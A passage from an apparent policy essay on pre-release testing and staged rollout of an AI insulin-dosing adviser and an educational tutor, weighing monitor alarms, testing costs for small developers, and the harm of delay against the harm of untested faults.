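Bortolato tried this in a simulated trial with 150 participants and five insulin strategies. When participants' insulin sensitivity was 25% lower than the simulator assumed, the monitor typically raised an alarm after four participant-days. When participants on two of the strategies ate an unreported bedtime snack, it took 32 participant-days. False alarms occurred in 2% of trials, but this rose to 95% if the simulator restarted each day from rest, ignoring the patient's history. The monitor had access to the simulated participants' exact state, which it would have to estimate for real patients. It also can't detect errors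 about doses that nobody gives. An alarm shows that the simulated evidence for the adviser no longer holds, which doesn't necessarily mean the adviser is unsafe. Under clause 10, that should be enough to stop the release from expanding.

Small developers can fairly complain about the cost of testing, though more about recruiting patients than running simulations. If simulating a 12-week trajectory takes a minute of computing, 15,372 of them take about four hours on 64 processors. Recruiting 300 patients and a comparison group of specialists is far more expensive. Public bodies could maintain the simulators and secret test cases, and several companies could share one comparison group. A company that can afford only a small study could still sell to a small number of patients and expand as evidence accumulates. Small companies should not be exempt altogether, because a wrong dose from a small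 company is just as dangerous as one from a large company.

Delay can also harm patients. Suppose 10,000 patients would use the adviser immediately and it would prevent severe lows in two of every 1,000 over six months. Waiting six months for tests would then lead to 20 severe lows that the adviser would have prevented. If there is also a 10% chance that the untested adviser has a fault that gives 3% of users a severe low before anyone stops it, releasing it immediately would cause 30 on average, so testing first is better. If the chance of such a fault were only 5%, the average would be 15 and immediate release would be better. Whether to test first therefore depends on how often new systems have serious faults, which nobody can estimate well without a register of past failures.

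Staged release makes the choice less stark. With 300 patients in the first stage, the same fault would cause about nine severe lows instead of 300, and the rule in clause 10 would probably suspend the adviser after the third. Delay is less harmful with the tutor. At the rate of gain in the Tennessee trial, a pupil would lose about 0.03 SD from waiting half a year. But a bad tutor would usually do modest harm before a teacher noticed, so schools could start sooner, with classes joining in random order over two or three terms. The classes still waiting would provide the comparison group that clause 6 requires.
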